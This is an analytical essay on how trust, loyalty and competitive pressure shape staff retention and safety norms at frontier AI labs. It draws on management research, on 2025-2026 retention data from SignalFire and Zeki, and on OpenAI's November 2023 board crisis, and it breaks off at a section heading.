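# Trust and staff retention at AI labs under competitive pressure

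## Trust, loyalty and safety norms inside an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. They compete for customers, investment and the fairly small number of researchers who know how to build such models. Most have published rules on how they will test a new model and what would lead them to hold it back. Employees have to carry out those rules, and how faithfully they do so when a competitor is close behind depends partly on what they think of their leaders, what keeps them at the company and what they would risk by objecting.

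Management researchers and psychologists studied trust, loyalty and safety norms long before AI labs existed, often among nurses and factory teams. Their concepts apply reasonably well to the labs, but their measurements need more care, because a researcher with several rival employers bidding for her is in an unusual position.

A safety norm is a rule or shared expectation about safe conduct, written or unwritten, such as finishing a test before release. Staff design and run the tests and decide which odd results to investigate, so they usually see failures first, and outsiders may never learn of one that staff let pass. Because a release needs their work, they also have some power over its timing and can insist on another test run or refuse to sign off. Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals.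 Researchers usually measure it through safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about what their organisation rewards and expects, and have tested how well it predicts accidents in other high-risk industries.

An invented case makes the concepts easier to tell apart. An engineer at a frontier lab runs the last safety test before a release, which checks whether users can persuade the model to help with a cyberattack. The test usually takes two weeks, and the second week matters because testers then move from single questions to long, patient persuasion. Her manager tells her that a rival is about to release a comparable model and that she has three days. The lab's written policy requires adequate testing but doesn't specify a number of days, and the two-week period is her team's habit.

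### Trust and its grounds

The engineer cannot check most of what she has just heard. The rival's release may be a rumour. Her manager says the team will finish the remaining tests after the launch, but she has no way to make that happen.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They say that being vulnerable means having something important to lose, and they distinguish the willingness to take that risk, which is trust, from actually taking it.

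Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation. An engineer asked to cut a test might comply because her manager decides her bonus, or because she thinks the test is pointless and has nothing at stake in it. She complies without trusting him in both cases, so an observer who saw only her compliance would learn very little about trust at the lab. Mayer and colleagues separate trust from predictability too, using the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger". The subordinate knows exactly what will follow bad news and therefore does not bring any. Such a manager is a hazard in a team that tests for dangerous behaviour.

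According to the same model, people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a superb researcher may be a poor judge of cybersecurity. Benevolence is the belief that the person wishes one well for reasons beyond their own profit. Integrity is the perception that the person keeps to their principles and that those principles are acceptable to whoever is judging. A chief executive who has always said that releasing first is the safest course, and who acts accordingly, is consistent, but an employee who rejects that principle will still not credit him with integrity. Two colleagues can therefore form opposite opinions of him from the same decision.

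Suppose the engineer's manager knows the field thoroughly and once took the blame for a mistake of hers, but last spring he promised to complete a shortened test after launch and never did. He does well on ability and benevolence and badly on integrity. Mayer and colleagues hold that a perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, but they treat each as a matter of degree and leave open how low one can fall before trust is lost. That depends partly on the engineer, since people differ in their general readiness to trust. They also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when a newcomer has only reputation and the public record to go on, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties deal with each other.

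Most of this is theory, built from a review of earlier work and framed as propositions for others to test. It also describes one person's trust in another, whereas lab employees often speak of trusting "leadership", a group that many of them have seldom met. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) comes closer to that situation. It followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment). A performance appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust in top management, and the effect was explained by their judgements of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. This is decent evidence that a change in procedure can affect trust in distant leaders, but it is harder to say whether a decision about appraisal forms tells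 us much about a decision to release a model.

### Speaking up in a team

By Wednesday the engineer has a worrying result that she does not fully understand. It may be a real weakness or a mistake in her setup. Reporting it would hold up forty people and might make her look foolish.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied this kind of hesitation. She defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, meaning that members expect the others not to embarrass, reject or punish someone who speaks up. "Safety" refers to the speaker, so a team can speak freely and still release a dangerous product. Psychological safety includes trust between individuals but belongs to the team as a whole. It can differ sharply between teams under one employer, and an average across those teams would hide the difference.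 In earlier research on medication errors, a nurse told Edmondson that on her team "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

Amy Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she calls learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, experimenting and talking about errors. The results were consistent with her prediction that psychological safety improves performance through this behaviour. Once she controlled for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own competence was not associated with learning behaviour. These are associations in one company, but they are relevant to AI labs, where teams rarely lack confidence in their competence.

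Edmondson cautions that learning behaviour takes time and may produce nothing, so it can lower efficiency in routine work. She expects it to help teams facing change or uncertainty. A manager with three days left sees the lost time at once, but sees a benefit only if the team finds something. Edmondson also separates psychological safety from cohesiveness, because earlier research had found that close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. The engineer may therefore find it hardest to say that the test is not good enough in a team that has worked late together for months.

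### What the engineer thought she had been promised

The engineer turned down a higher salary elsewhere to join the lab because the recruiter assured her that safety came before launch dates. Her employment contract contains no such promise. Psychologists would consider the assurance part of her psychological contract, which Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, describe as an employee's beliefs about the reciprocal obligations between her and the organisation.

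These are her beliefs, and her manager may sincerely deny that anyone promised her two weeks for every test. The organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau (2011), in *Psychological contract*, defines breach as an organisation's failure to meet one or more of these obligations in proportion to what the employee has contributed. Morrison and Robinson use violation to mean the anger and betrayal that often follow when an employee perceives a breach. In their account, the employee interprets the breach before she has these feelings. The engineer may see a breach but feel little if she concludes that her manager had no choice and hated giving the order. She will probably feel betrayed by the same three-day test if she learns that he chose it a month ago and invented the rumour about the rival.

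Rousseau links keeping such commitments to satisfaction, motivation, performance and retention. This matters especially for a company that recruits people by promising to build AI safely. Its employees see that promise as creating obligations beyond those in their written contracts, and some accepted lower pay because of them.

### What ties people to an employer

The engineer may be angry and still stay. In 1991 the psychologists John Meyer and Natalie Allen proposed three kinds of commitment, meaning whatever binds a person to an employer. With affective commitment, she stays because she is attached to the employer and wants to stay. With continuance commitment, she stays because she needs to, given what she would lose by leaving. With normative commitment, she stays because she feels obliged to.

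The usual questionnaire has 24 items, eight for each kind of commitment. QIC-WD's *Organizational Commitment*, a summary by an American centre on the child-welfare workforce, gives sample items. One for continuance commitment reads, "I feel that I have too few options to consider leaving this organization", and one for normative commitment is about whether it would feel wrong to leave even for a better job. *Further Assessments of Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment*, a test on 2,301 nurses, generally confirmed that the three kinds exist but found large measurement error in some of the questions.

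According to *The three-component model of organisational commitment*, a university teaching text, people high in continuance or normative commitment are less inclined to quit. Normative commitment is also associated with better attendance and performance, while continuance commitment has a neutral or negative relation to both. A lab's retention rate, the share of a defined group still employed after a stated time, doesn't show whether people stayed because they believe in the company or because they are waiting for their shares.

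Continuance commitment has two parts. *Extension of the Three-Component Model of Commitment to Five Foci*, which surveyed 478 university alumni and 186 hospital nurses, found that "high sacrifice", what a person would lose by leaving, could be distinguished from "low alternatives", the lack of anywhere else to go. A sought-after AI researcher rarely lacks alternatives, but she can have a great deal to lose by leaving, because much of her pay may be in shares that vest gradually.

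The same study measured commitment to the organisation, the occupation, the supervisor, the work group and customers separately, and found that the three kinds of commitment could be distinguished for each. This is a good reason to be wary of the word "loyalty" when it isn't clear what someone is loyal to. In an AI lab, the word commonly covers attachment to a leader, to colleagues, to a mission and to one's own shares. Attachment to shares is closer to self-interest, but it looks much the same from outside.

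These attachments can lead the engineer to different decisions. If she is devoted to the chief executive, she cuts the test because he needs the launch. Loyalty to her colleagues might make her avoid delaying them, or refuse to cut the test if they would be blamed for a failure. Belief in the mission might lead her to insist on the full two weeks, or persuade her that a careful lab must not fall behind a careless one. Her shares probably rise with a punctual launch and fall with a scandal, which gives her a reason to release quickly and say little about Wednesday's result. If she stays and says nothing, nobody can tell which attachment moved her. It becomes easier to tell when they conflict, for instance when the leader she admires leaves for another company but her shares are in the old one.

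### Leaving or objecting

When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, or they can object in order to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their standard names, exit and voice, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The engineer can still use voice by arguing with her manager, taking the matter to the head of safety, writing to the board or going to the press. She can exit by accepting the offer that a rival sent her last month, or she can do neither.

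Easy exit often disciplines a bad organisation, but Hirschman argued that it can also weaken voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. He thought the customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained hardest, had switched to lorries, while public funds cushioned the railways against the lost revenue. By the same reasoning, the lab employees most troubled by a shortened test may be the first to leave, and the next shortened test would then meet less resistance.

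Hirschman did not think blocking exit would cure this, because objections carry more weight when the people making them could leave. A manager listens more closely to an engineer who might quit. Voice therefore works best when exit is possible but not too easy or attractive. Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant attachment to the organisation, delays exit and so gives voice time to work. But it can also weaken voice. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government and would not resign; their colleagues came to expect the dissent and could discount it in advance. An engineer who objects before every launch but always signs off may be discounted in the same way.

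He also saw that people are sometimes still affected by an organization after they leave it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people whom the public school educated. Similarly, an employee who leaves a frontier lab over safety still lives in a world where that lab releases models. Unlike a dissatisfied customer of a shoe shop, she therefore has a reason to stay and argue, and to keep arguing in public if she leaves.

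### How competition reaches the staff

Competition between labs affects individual employees in three main ways, and the engineer has experienced all three in one week.

Deadlines are the most obvious pressure on safety testing. A shorter timetable leaves less time for tests and makes every doubtful result harder to investigate. If testing has been cut to three days, a day spent on a false alarm uses a third of the time. People who know the launch date can work out which questions are unwelcome without a manager telling them to ignore a warning.

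An outside job offer can give an engineer more leverage in a dispute over testing if she is willing to use it, because her manager would rather accept a week's delay than lose her. It can also make leaving quietly easier than arguing for a month. Her employer may respond with more money or shares, which raises the cost of leaving but does not by itself repair a broken promise about testing.

The third route is the argument that rivals will go ahead anyway, so delay would weaken the lab's position without making the world any safer. This argument has some merit. If a comparable model really will be public on Friday, holding this one back prevents less harm than it otherwise would, and a lab that drops out of contention may lose its influence over how others behave. But the argument depends on a claim about the rival that the engineer cannot verify, and if every lab reasons this way, each lab's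 decision to go ahead gives the others evidence that their rivals will not wait. It also fits her case badly, because her test looks for weaknesses in this particular model, and a rival's launch does not remove them.

Unlike the other two routes, the argument also changes what counts as a broken promise. An engineer who accepts it may decide that a responsible lab would test for three days in the circumstances. She then sees no breach, still trusts her manager and stays, even though the test is eleven days shorter. An engineer who rejects it may see the same order as proof that the lab never meant what it told her. Trust can therefore be high while a safety norm weakens, or low while the norm survives because one stubborn employee will not sign.

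For that reason, four questions apply to any real case of this kind, and each needs its own evidence:

- **What pressure was there?** A documented deadline or a job offer is better evidence than a general reference to the race between labs.
- **What held people, or drove them out?** The answer has to name the object of loyalty and the cost of leaving, because a decision to stay is compatible with nearly any motive.
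- **What happened to the safety norm?** Staff may have kept it, bent it once, or rewritten it so that the shorter test became the rule.
- **What happened to trust?** Here the useful evidence is whose trust in whom changed, and whether it was ability, benevolence or integrity that people came to doubt.

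## What the retention figures of 2025 and 2026 measure

Two companies have published figures on how well the frontier labs keep their staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, measured how many recruits were still with their employer after two years. In 2026, Zeki Data, a British firm that collects information on skilled workers, counted how many researchers and engineers each lab hired for every one who left. Anthropic ranked first on both measures. But a lab can do well on Zeki's measure while losing a fifth of its staff every year, and neither set of figures includes a survey of what employees thought of their leaders.

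### How many recruits stay for two years

SignalFire, which runs a database tracking more than 650 million people, took its retention figures from what employees report on LinkedIn. Of the people who had joined at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures cover 2023 and 2024. SignalFire left out xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek because they had not operated throughout that period, and it counted Meta as one company because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately.

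Press accounts disagree about who these people were. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described them as employees hired over the last two years. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, wrote that they had joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire's wording rules out Nolan's description, since someone who joined in 2024 could not have finished a second year by May 2025, when the report came out. Jackson's dates do not appear in the report, but they fit it reasonably well, because Anthropic began in 2021 and anyone who had worked there for two full years by spring 2025 had joined by spring 2023. An employee who joined in February 2022 and left in April 2024 counts as retained, so the 80% is not the share of early staff still at Anthropic today.

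Most companies report an attrition rate, the share of the workforce that leaves in a year. If a company loses the same fraction *a* of a group each year, the share remaining after two years is (1 − *a*)². For Anthropic that gives *a* = 1 − √0.80, or about 10.6% a year. The same sum for the other companies, and a projection to four years at the same rate, gives:

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Still there after four years at that rate |
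|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 45% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20.0% | 41% |

The constant departure rate is a simplification. Share schemes often give recruits nothing until they have stayed a year, so departures may cluster just after that point.

SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) calls Anthropic's figure "world-class across the tech industry at large". Two of the firm's other reports allow a rough check. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at the technology companies it studied stayed for four years, down from nearly 59% in 2015. That is a loss of about 15% a year, so Anthropic and DeepMind do better than the industry and OpenAI and Meta do worse. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at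 12 large technology companies at about 9%, without giving the period, which is lower than the implied rate at any of the four labs. This second comparison is probably too harsh on the labs, because it includes engineers who have been in their jobs for many years, and they tend to leave less often than recruits. Anthropic's retention looks good on these comparisons, but not extraordinary.

SignalFire doesn't give the size of its cohorts, but Anthropic's must have been small because the company was so young. If it contained 200 people, the two-percentage-point lead over DeepMind would equal four people, and chance could move Anthropic's 80% retention rate by five or six points in either direction. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

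Meta's 64% is the least useful of the four figures. It covers the whole company, and Meta laid off thousands of people in late 2022 and 2023. Its AI researchers may have left at a quite different rate from other staff. Jackson reports that by August 2025 only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's language model, still worked there, which is 21% after about two and a half years. Reporters notice such teams because so many members have left, so one cannot generalise from them, but the example shows how far a single team can differ from the company-wide average.

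### Hires for every departure

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports findings from Zeki, which compiled public information in August 2026 on 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a job title common at the newer labs. It excluded managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and everyone in a non-technical job. Nolan notes that the total may be too low because Zeki relied on public information.

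Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hired divided by the number who left in the same period. For 2025 it was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

Hiring affects the ratio of hires to departures just as much as leaving does, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that staff are loyal. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people loses 200 in a year and hires 1,000, while a firm of 5,000 loses 500 and also hires 1,000. The smaller firm has the higher ratio, 5 compared with 2, even though it lost 20% of its people and the larger firm lost only 10%.

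The two measures can be connected if the company's growth is known. Measure growth and attrition as shares of the headcount at the start of the year, and write *R* for the ratio. Then:

growth = attrition × (*R* − 1)

In the example, the smaller firm grew by 80% (20% × 4) and the larger one by 10% (10% × 1). Zeki also estimated how fast research and engineering staff had grown since 2022: about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Dividing those growth rates by *R* − 1 gives attrition of about 7% a year at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because they combine growth averaged over several years with ratios for 2025 alone. They are not far from the 10.6% and 18.1% derived from SignalFire's figures, which cover an earlier period and all kinds of staff. OpenAI has probably lost people at roughly two or three times Anthropic's rate. The ratios of 22 and 5.7 make the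 difference look larger because Anthropic was also growing faster.

DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2 is harder to interpret because Nolan gives no separate numbers for hires and departures. At a ratio of 2, a lab hires two people for each one who leaves, so its growth and attrition rates are equal. If DeepMind's research and engineering staff were still growing by 27% a year, Zeki's average since 2022, the lab would also be losing 27% a year, more than double the rate implied by SignalFire's data. If attrition had stayed near 12%, growth would have slowed to about 12%, and weaker hiring would account for most of the change.

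The starting point may also be too high. Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of the quarter when the ratio was 12. Nolan does not say how Zeki treated Brain's researchers. If Zeki counted them as arrivals, the merger accounts for part of the later decline. The end point is uncertain too, because Zeki compiled its data before the third quarter of 2026 ended.

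Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had already rejected talk of a talent drain in June 2026. In Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*, he said DeepMind had the "biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab and won its fair share of top people. A ratio of 2 is consistent with this, because a lab with that ratio is still growing. Google did not respond when Nolan asked about Zeki's findings.

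DeepMind may have gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems over the past 12 months, even though Nolan describes Zeki's findings as a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but DeepMind hired more people than it lost. If it hired two people for each one who left, then for every 100 leavers it lost 19 specialists and gained 31. Their number would have grown at any ratio of hires to departures above about 1.23, although their share of the staff would have fallen.

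Nolan also describes heavy losses from the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Of the 2021 paper's 29 authors, 13 have left. That is roughly 11% a year over five years, about the same as the rate for DeepMind as a whole in SignalFire's data, though the individuals who left may well have been exceptional.

### Why Anthropic's ratio is 22 in one source and 2.7 in another

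SignalFire's August 2025 report found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, a summary of press coverage, gives the ratios of hires to departures as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Zeki's ratio of 22 for Anthropic is about eight times SignalFire's. Zeki's ratios for OpenAI and Meta are 2.6 times and about one and a half times SignalFire's.

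The SignalFire and Zeki figures cover different periods. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), SignalFire's ratio covers one year, presumably the year up to the summer of 2025, while Zeki used the whole of 2025. The periods overlap by some months, so the dates can explain only part of the large gap between the figures.

The difference in whom SignalFire and Zeki counted probably matters more. SignalFire selected people whose titles match standard engineering jobs, such as software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers. Zeki concentrated on research and advanced engineering, and included "members of technical staff". If SignalFire's software handled that title inconsistently, an engineer who edited her profile could have dropped out of its count without leaving the company. The ratio of hires to departures is also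 very sensitive when few people leave. A lab that hires 440 people and loses 20 has a ratio of 22. If another 20 had left without updating their profiles, the true ratio would be 11. The lab would have to lose 164 people in total for the ratio to fall to 2.68.

Data of this kind miss some departures. Jackson mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but whose public profiles did not yet show the move. People like to announce a new job but may be slower to close the entry for the old one, which would push any such ratio upwards. A DeepMind researcher on a paid non-compete may appear to be employed there for months after she has stopped working.

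The formula above can be used to test both ratios. SignalFire's ratio of 2.68, combined with the 10.6% annual attrition implied by its retention figure, implies that Anthropic's engineering staff grew by about 18% in a year. Zeki estimates that a similar group grew by 152%. If that is anywhere near right, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost engineers equal to about 90% of its starting headcount within twelve months, which is very hard to believe of a company with 80% two-year retention. Zeki's ratio of 22 fits much better with what is known about Anthropic's growth, although missed departures may well have inflated it. SignalFire has not explained how its ratio and its retention figure fit together, so its ratio deserves little weight.

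### Moves between rivals

SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the equivalent ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It did not publish the number of moves behind either ratio.

SignalFire does not appear to have adjusted for the size of each lab, although the phrase "more likely" implies that it did. It concedes that some of the imbalance was to be expected because DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team, and size would not matter if it had compared rates per engineer. Suppose one lab has 1,000 engineers and another has 250, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other in a year. Twenty people go from the large lab to the small one and five go back, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. A lab that is hiring quickly also has more jobs to offer,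 which tilts the flow further toward it.

So part of the 8 and the 11 may reflect size and growth, but I see no reason to doubt the direction.

Zeki's later data are consistent with it. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French lab Mistral AI gained most from the decline.

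### Safety staff, newer recruits and reasons for staying

Neither source gives separate figures for safety staff, whose departures matter most to whether a lab keeps its safety rules. If a lab of 3,000 lost an entire safety team of 30 in one year, its company-wide attrition rate would rise by only one percentage point. The published figures also don't separate resignations from dismissals, so a lab that dismissed its most persistent critics would show the same attrition as one whose critics resigned.

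Anthropic's 80% retention figure also dates from when the company was much smaller. At growth of 152% a year, headcount multiplies by about 16 in three years, so the researchers and engineers who were there in August 2023 could make up no more than about 6% of those there in August 2026. The newcomers may have different motives. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not for the mission. The report is second-hand, but if he is right, the retention of early recruits is a poor guide to how long later ones will stay.

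The retention figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are also harder to interpret because they come from a period when the companies' value was growing steeply and staff had good reason to wait for their shares. 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026) reported in late November that Anthropic had completed its stock-market listing. All the retention data predate the listing. Once employees can sell their shares freely, it should be easier to see how many had been staying for them.

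SignalFire's June 2026 report contains no new retention figures for the labs. It does show that they increasingly resemble ordinary large companies, with 9.2% of their staff in human resources and recruiting and 5.1% in finance, so a company-wide retention rate is now a weaker measure of researcher retention. Both sets of published results omit some newer labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that the start-up Thinking Machines had lost its fourth co-founder within a year, but that is too few people to calculate a retention rate.

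SignalFire calls retention "a lagging indicator of trust and impact", but it did not measure trust. Its July 2025 article, written with Anthropic's head of recruiting for sales and related roles, says that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. It describes regular question-and-answer sessions with leaders, written reviews of failed experiments and anonymous feedback channels, and reports that 88% of candidates for technical jobs accepted Anthropic's offers. These practices might well build trust, but the account comes from someone whose job is to attract people to the company, and the acceptance rate reflects what candidates expected before they had worked there. LinkedIn profiles don't show whether employees stay because they believe in the mission or because of what they would lose by leaving, but a questionnaire like the one for the three kinds of commitment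 could.

The most direct evidence about motives in this material comes from Nolan's interviews with three current and two former DeepMind employees. They mentioned rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, but also low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

 

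In Rousseau's terms, this engineer was describing a breach of the psychological contract, since the employer had changed the work people believed they had signed up for. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think this may have made the lab less attractive to scientists. Five interviews are too few to show how common the feeling was, and the timing alone does not prove that the publication rules caused anyone to leave.

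## OpenAI, November 2023: the staff threaten to leave with their chief executive

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter warning that they might leave unless certain conditions were met. Several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit, so this episode is better documented than most disputes inside frontier labs. However, the witnesses were mostly executives and directors, and much less is known about what the other signers were thinking.

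OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of that company. According to Fortune (2023), employees and investors had to accept that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first". The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without a vote by either group.

### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday 16 November, four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his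 communications with the board" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports that three more people had left, including the director of research.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*). The board instead considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Sutskever opposed the proposal, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

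Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, hired Altman the same night, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

In a letter released on Monday, employees called on the directors to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman, and warned that they might otherwise follow the two men to Microsoft. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* counted more than 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Field gives a later total of more than 750. The usual description, "more than 700 of about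 770", is correct but slightly low. The Associated Press, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed and served with two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

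### The board's reasons and the staff's information

Most of what is now known about the board's reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started its rival xAI. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that no single act led to the dismissal. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. In the same live coverage, Field and Lopatto (2026) add that Altman had not been fully open with the board about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund.

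Sutskever had also given the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He did not show Altman the memo because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

The memo was long but thinly sourced. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job without checking it with the executive who had told her. He did not speak to other people named in the memo either, because it "didn't occur" to him. He called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced. Toner conceded that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman before acting. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman told the court that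 there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

Several witnesses described similar conduct, but some were drawing on the same source. Toner's complaint about ChatGPT does not depend on Murati, and Murati gave her own evidence under oath. The directors seem to have had real grounds for distrust, but they had checked too little to persuade anyone who did not already share that distrust.

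The board hardly tried to persuade the staff. It had told employees little beyond its statement about Altman's candour, and according to PYMNTS, their letter complained that it had produced no evidence for its allegations. Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, promised to investigate a process that had "seriously damaged our trust". Murati could have told her colleagues much more, but according to Toner, she showed no interest in telling them that her own complaints had contributed to the decision to fire Altman.

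Toner then made matters worse in a meeting with the executives. They told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers her replying that it would be consistent. A charter that puts the mission above the company does allow for that, and Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think these qualified. Employees heard that a director they seldom saw might accept the end of their company, for reasons she had not explained to them.

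The staff's letter said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". These complaints are close to the grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues identified, particularly ability and benevolence. The letter is better evidence that staff distrusted the board than that they trusted Altman.

### How the threat defeated the board's legal authority

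The board legally controlled OpenAI, but it could not make anyone work there. If nearly all the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled a company, but one with almost nobody left to build or test its models. The same people would have continued their work at Microsoft, which the nonprofit did not control. Even a director willing to see OpenAI disappear for the sake of its mission would have had to ask whether that would advance the mission.

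The threat was believable because Brockman and several researchers had already left, Altman had a new job where others could join him, and Microsoft had offered to take everyone. Field and Lopatto report Nadella's testimony that he wanted Altman and Brockman at Microsoft so that they would not start a competitor.

The threat also grew stronger as people joined it, because each signature made leaving more attractive to the next person. An engineer who left alone would lose her colleagues, but if 700 others were leaving too, she would keep most of them by going and lose most of them by staying. The final count is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the average signer felt.

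Many of the staff may well never have left. Their letter said only that they "may choose to resign", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was verbal, according to Wccftech, citing interviews by Business Insider. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), drawing on the same reporting, reports that staff had little enthusiasm for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic.

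The directors had reason to give way even if they were not certain that people would leave. Doing so would mean losing their seats and their say over who ran the company, but ignoring a genuine threat might have meant losing the company itself. They had no other team to put in place because the merger with Anthropic was no longer an option.

How much the staff contributed to the result is harder to judge, because investors also wanted Altman back. Murati's text messages suggest that it mattered a great deal that the staff had won over Sutskever, one of the four people who dismissed Altman. On Monday morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning, and cited Sutskever's signature as evidence.

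The option of leaving strengthened the employees' voice, as Hirschman would have expected, but they used it against the board, which was responsible for overseeing their chief executive. Staff can use a credible threat to leave to shield a leader from scrutiny as easily as they can use it to defend a safety rule against one.

### Four explanations for the signatures

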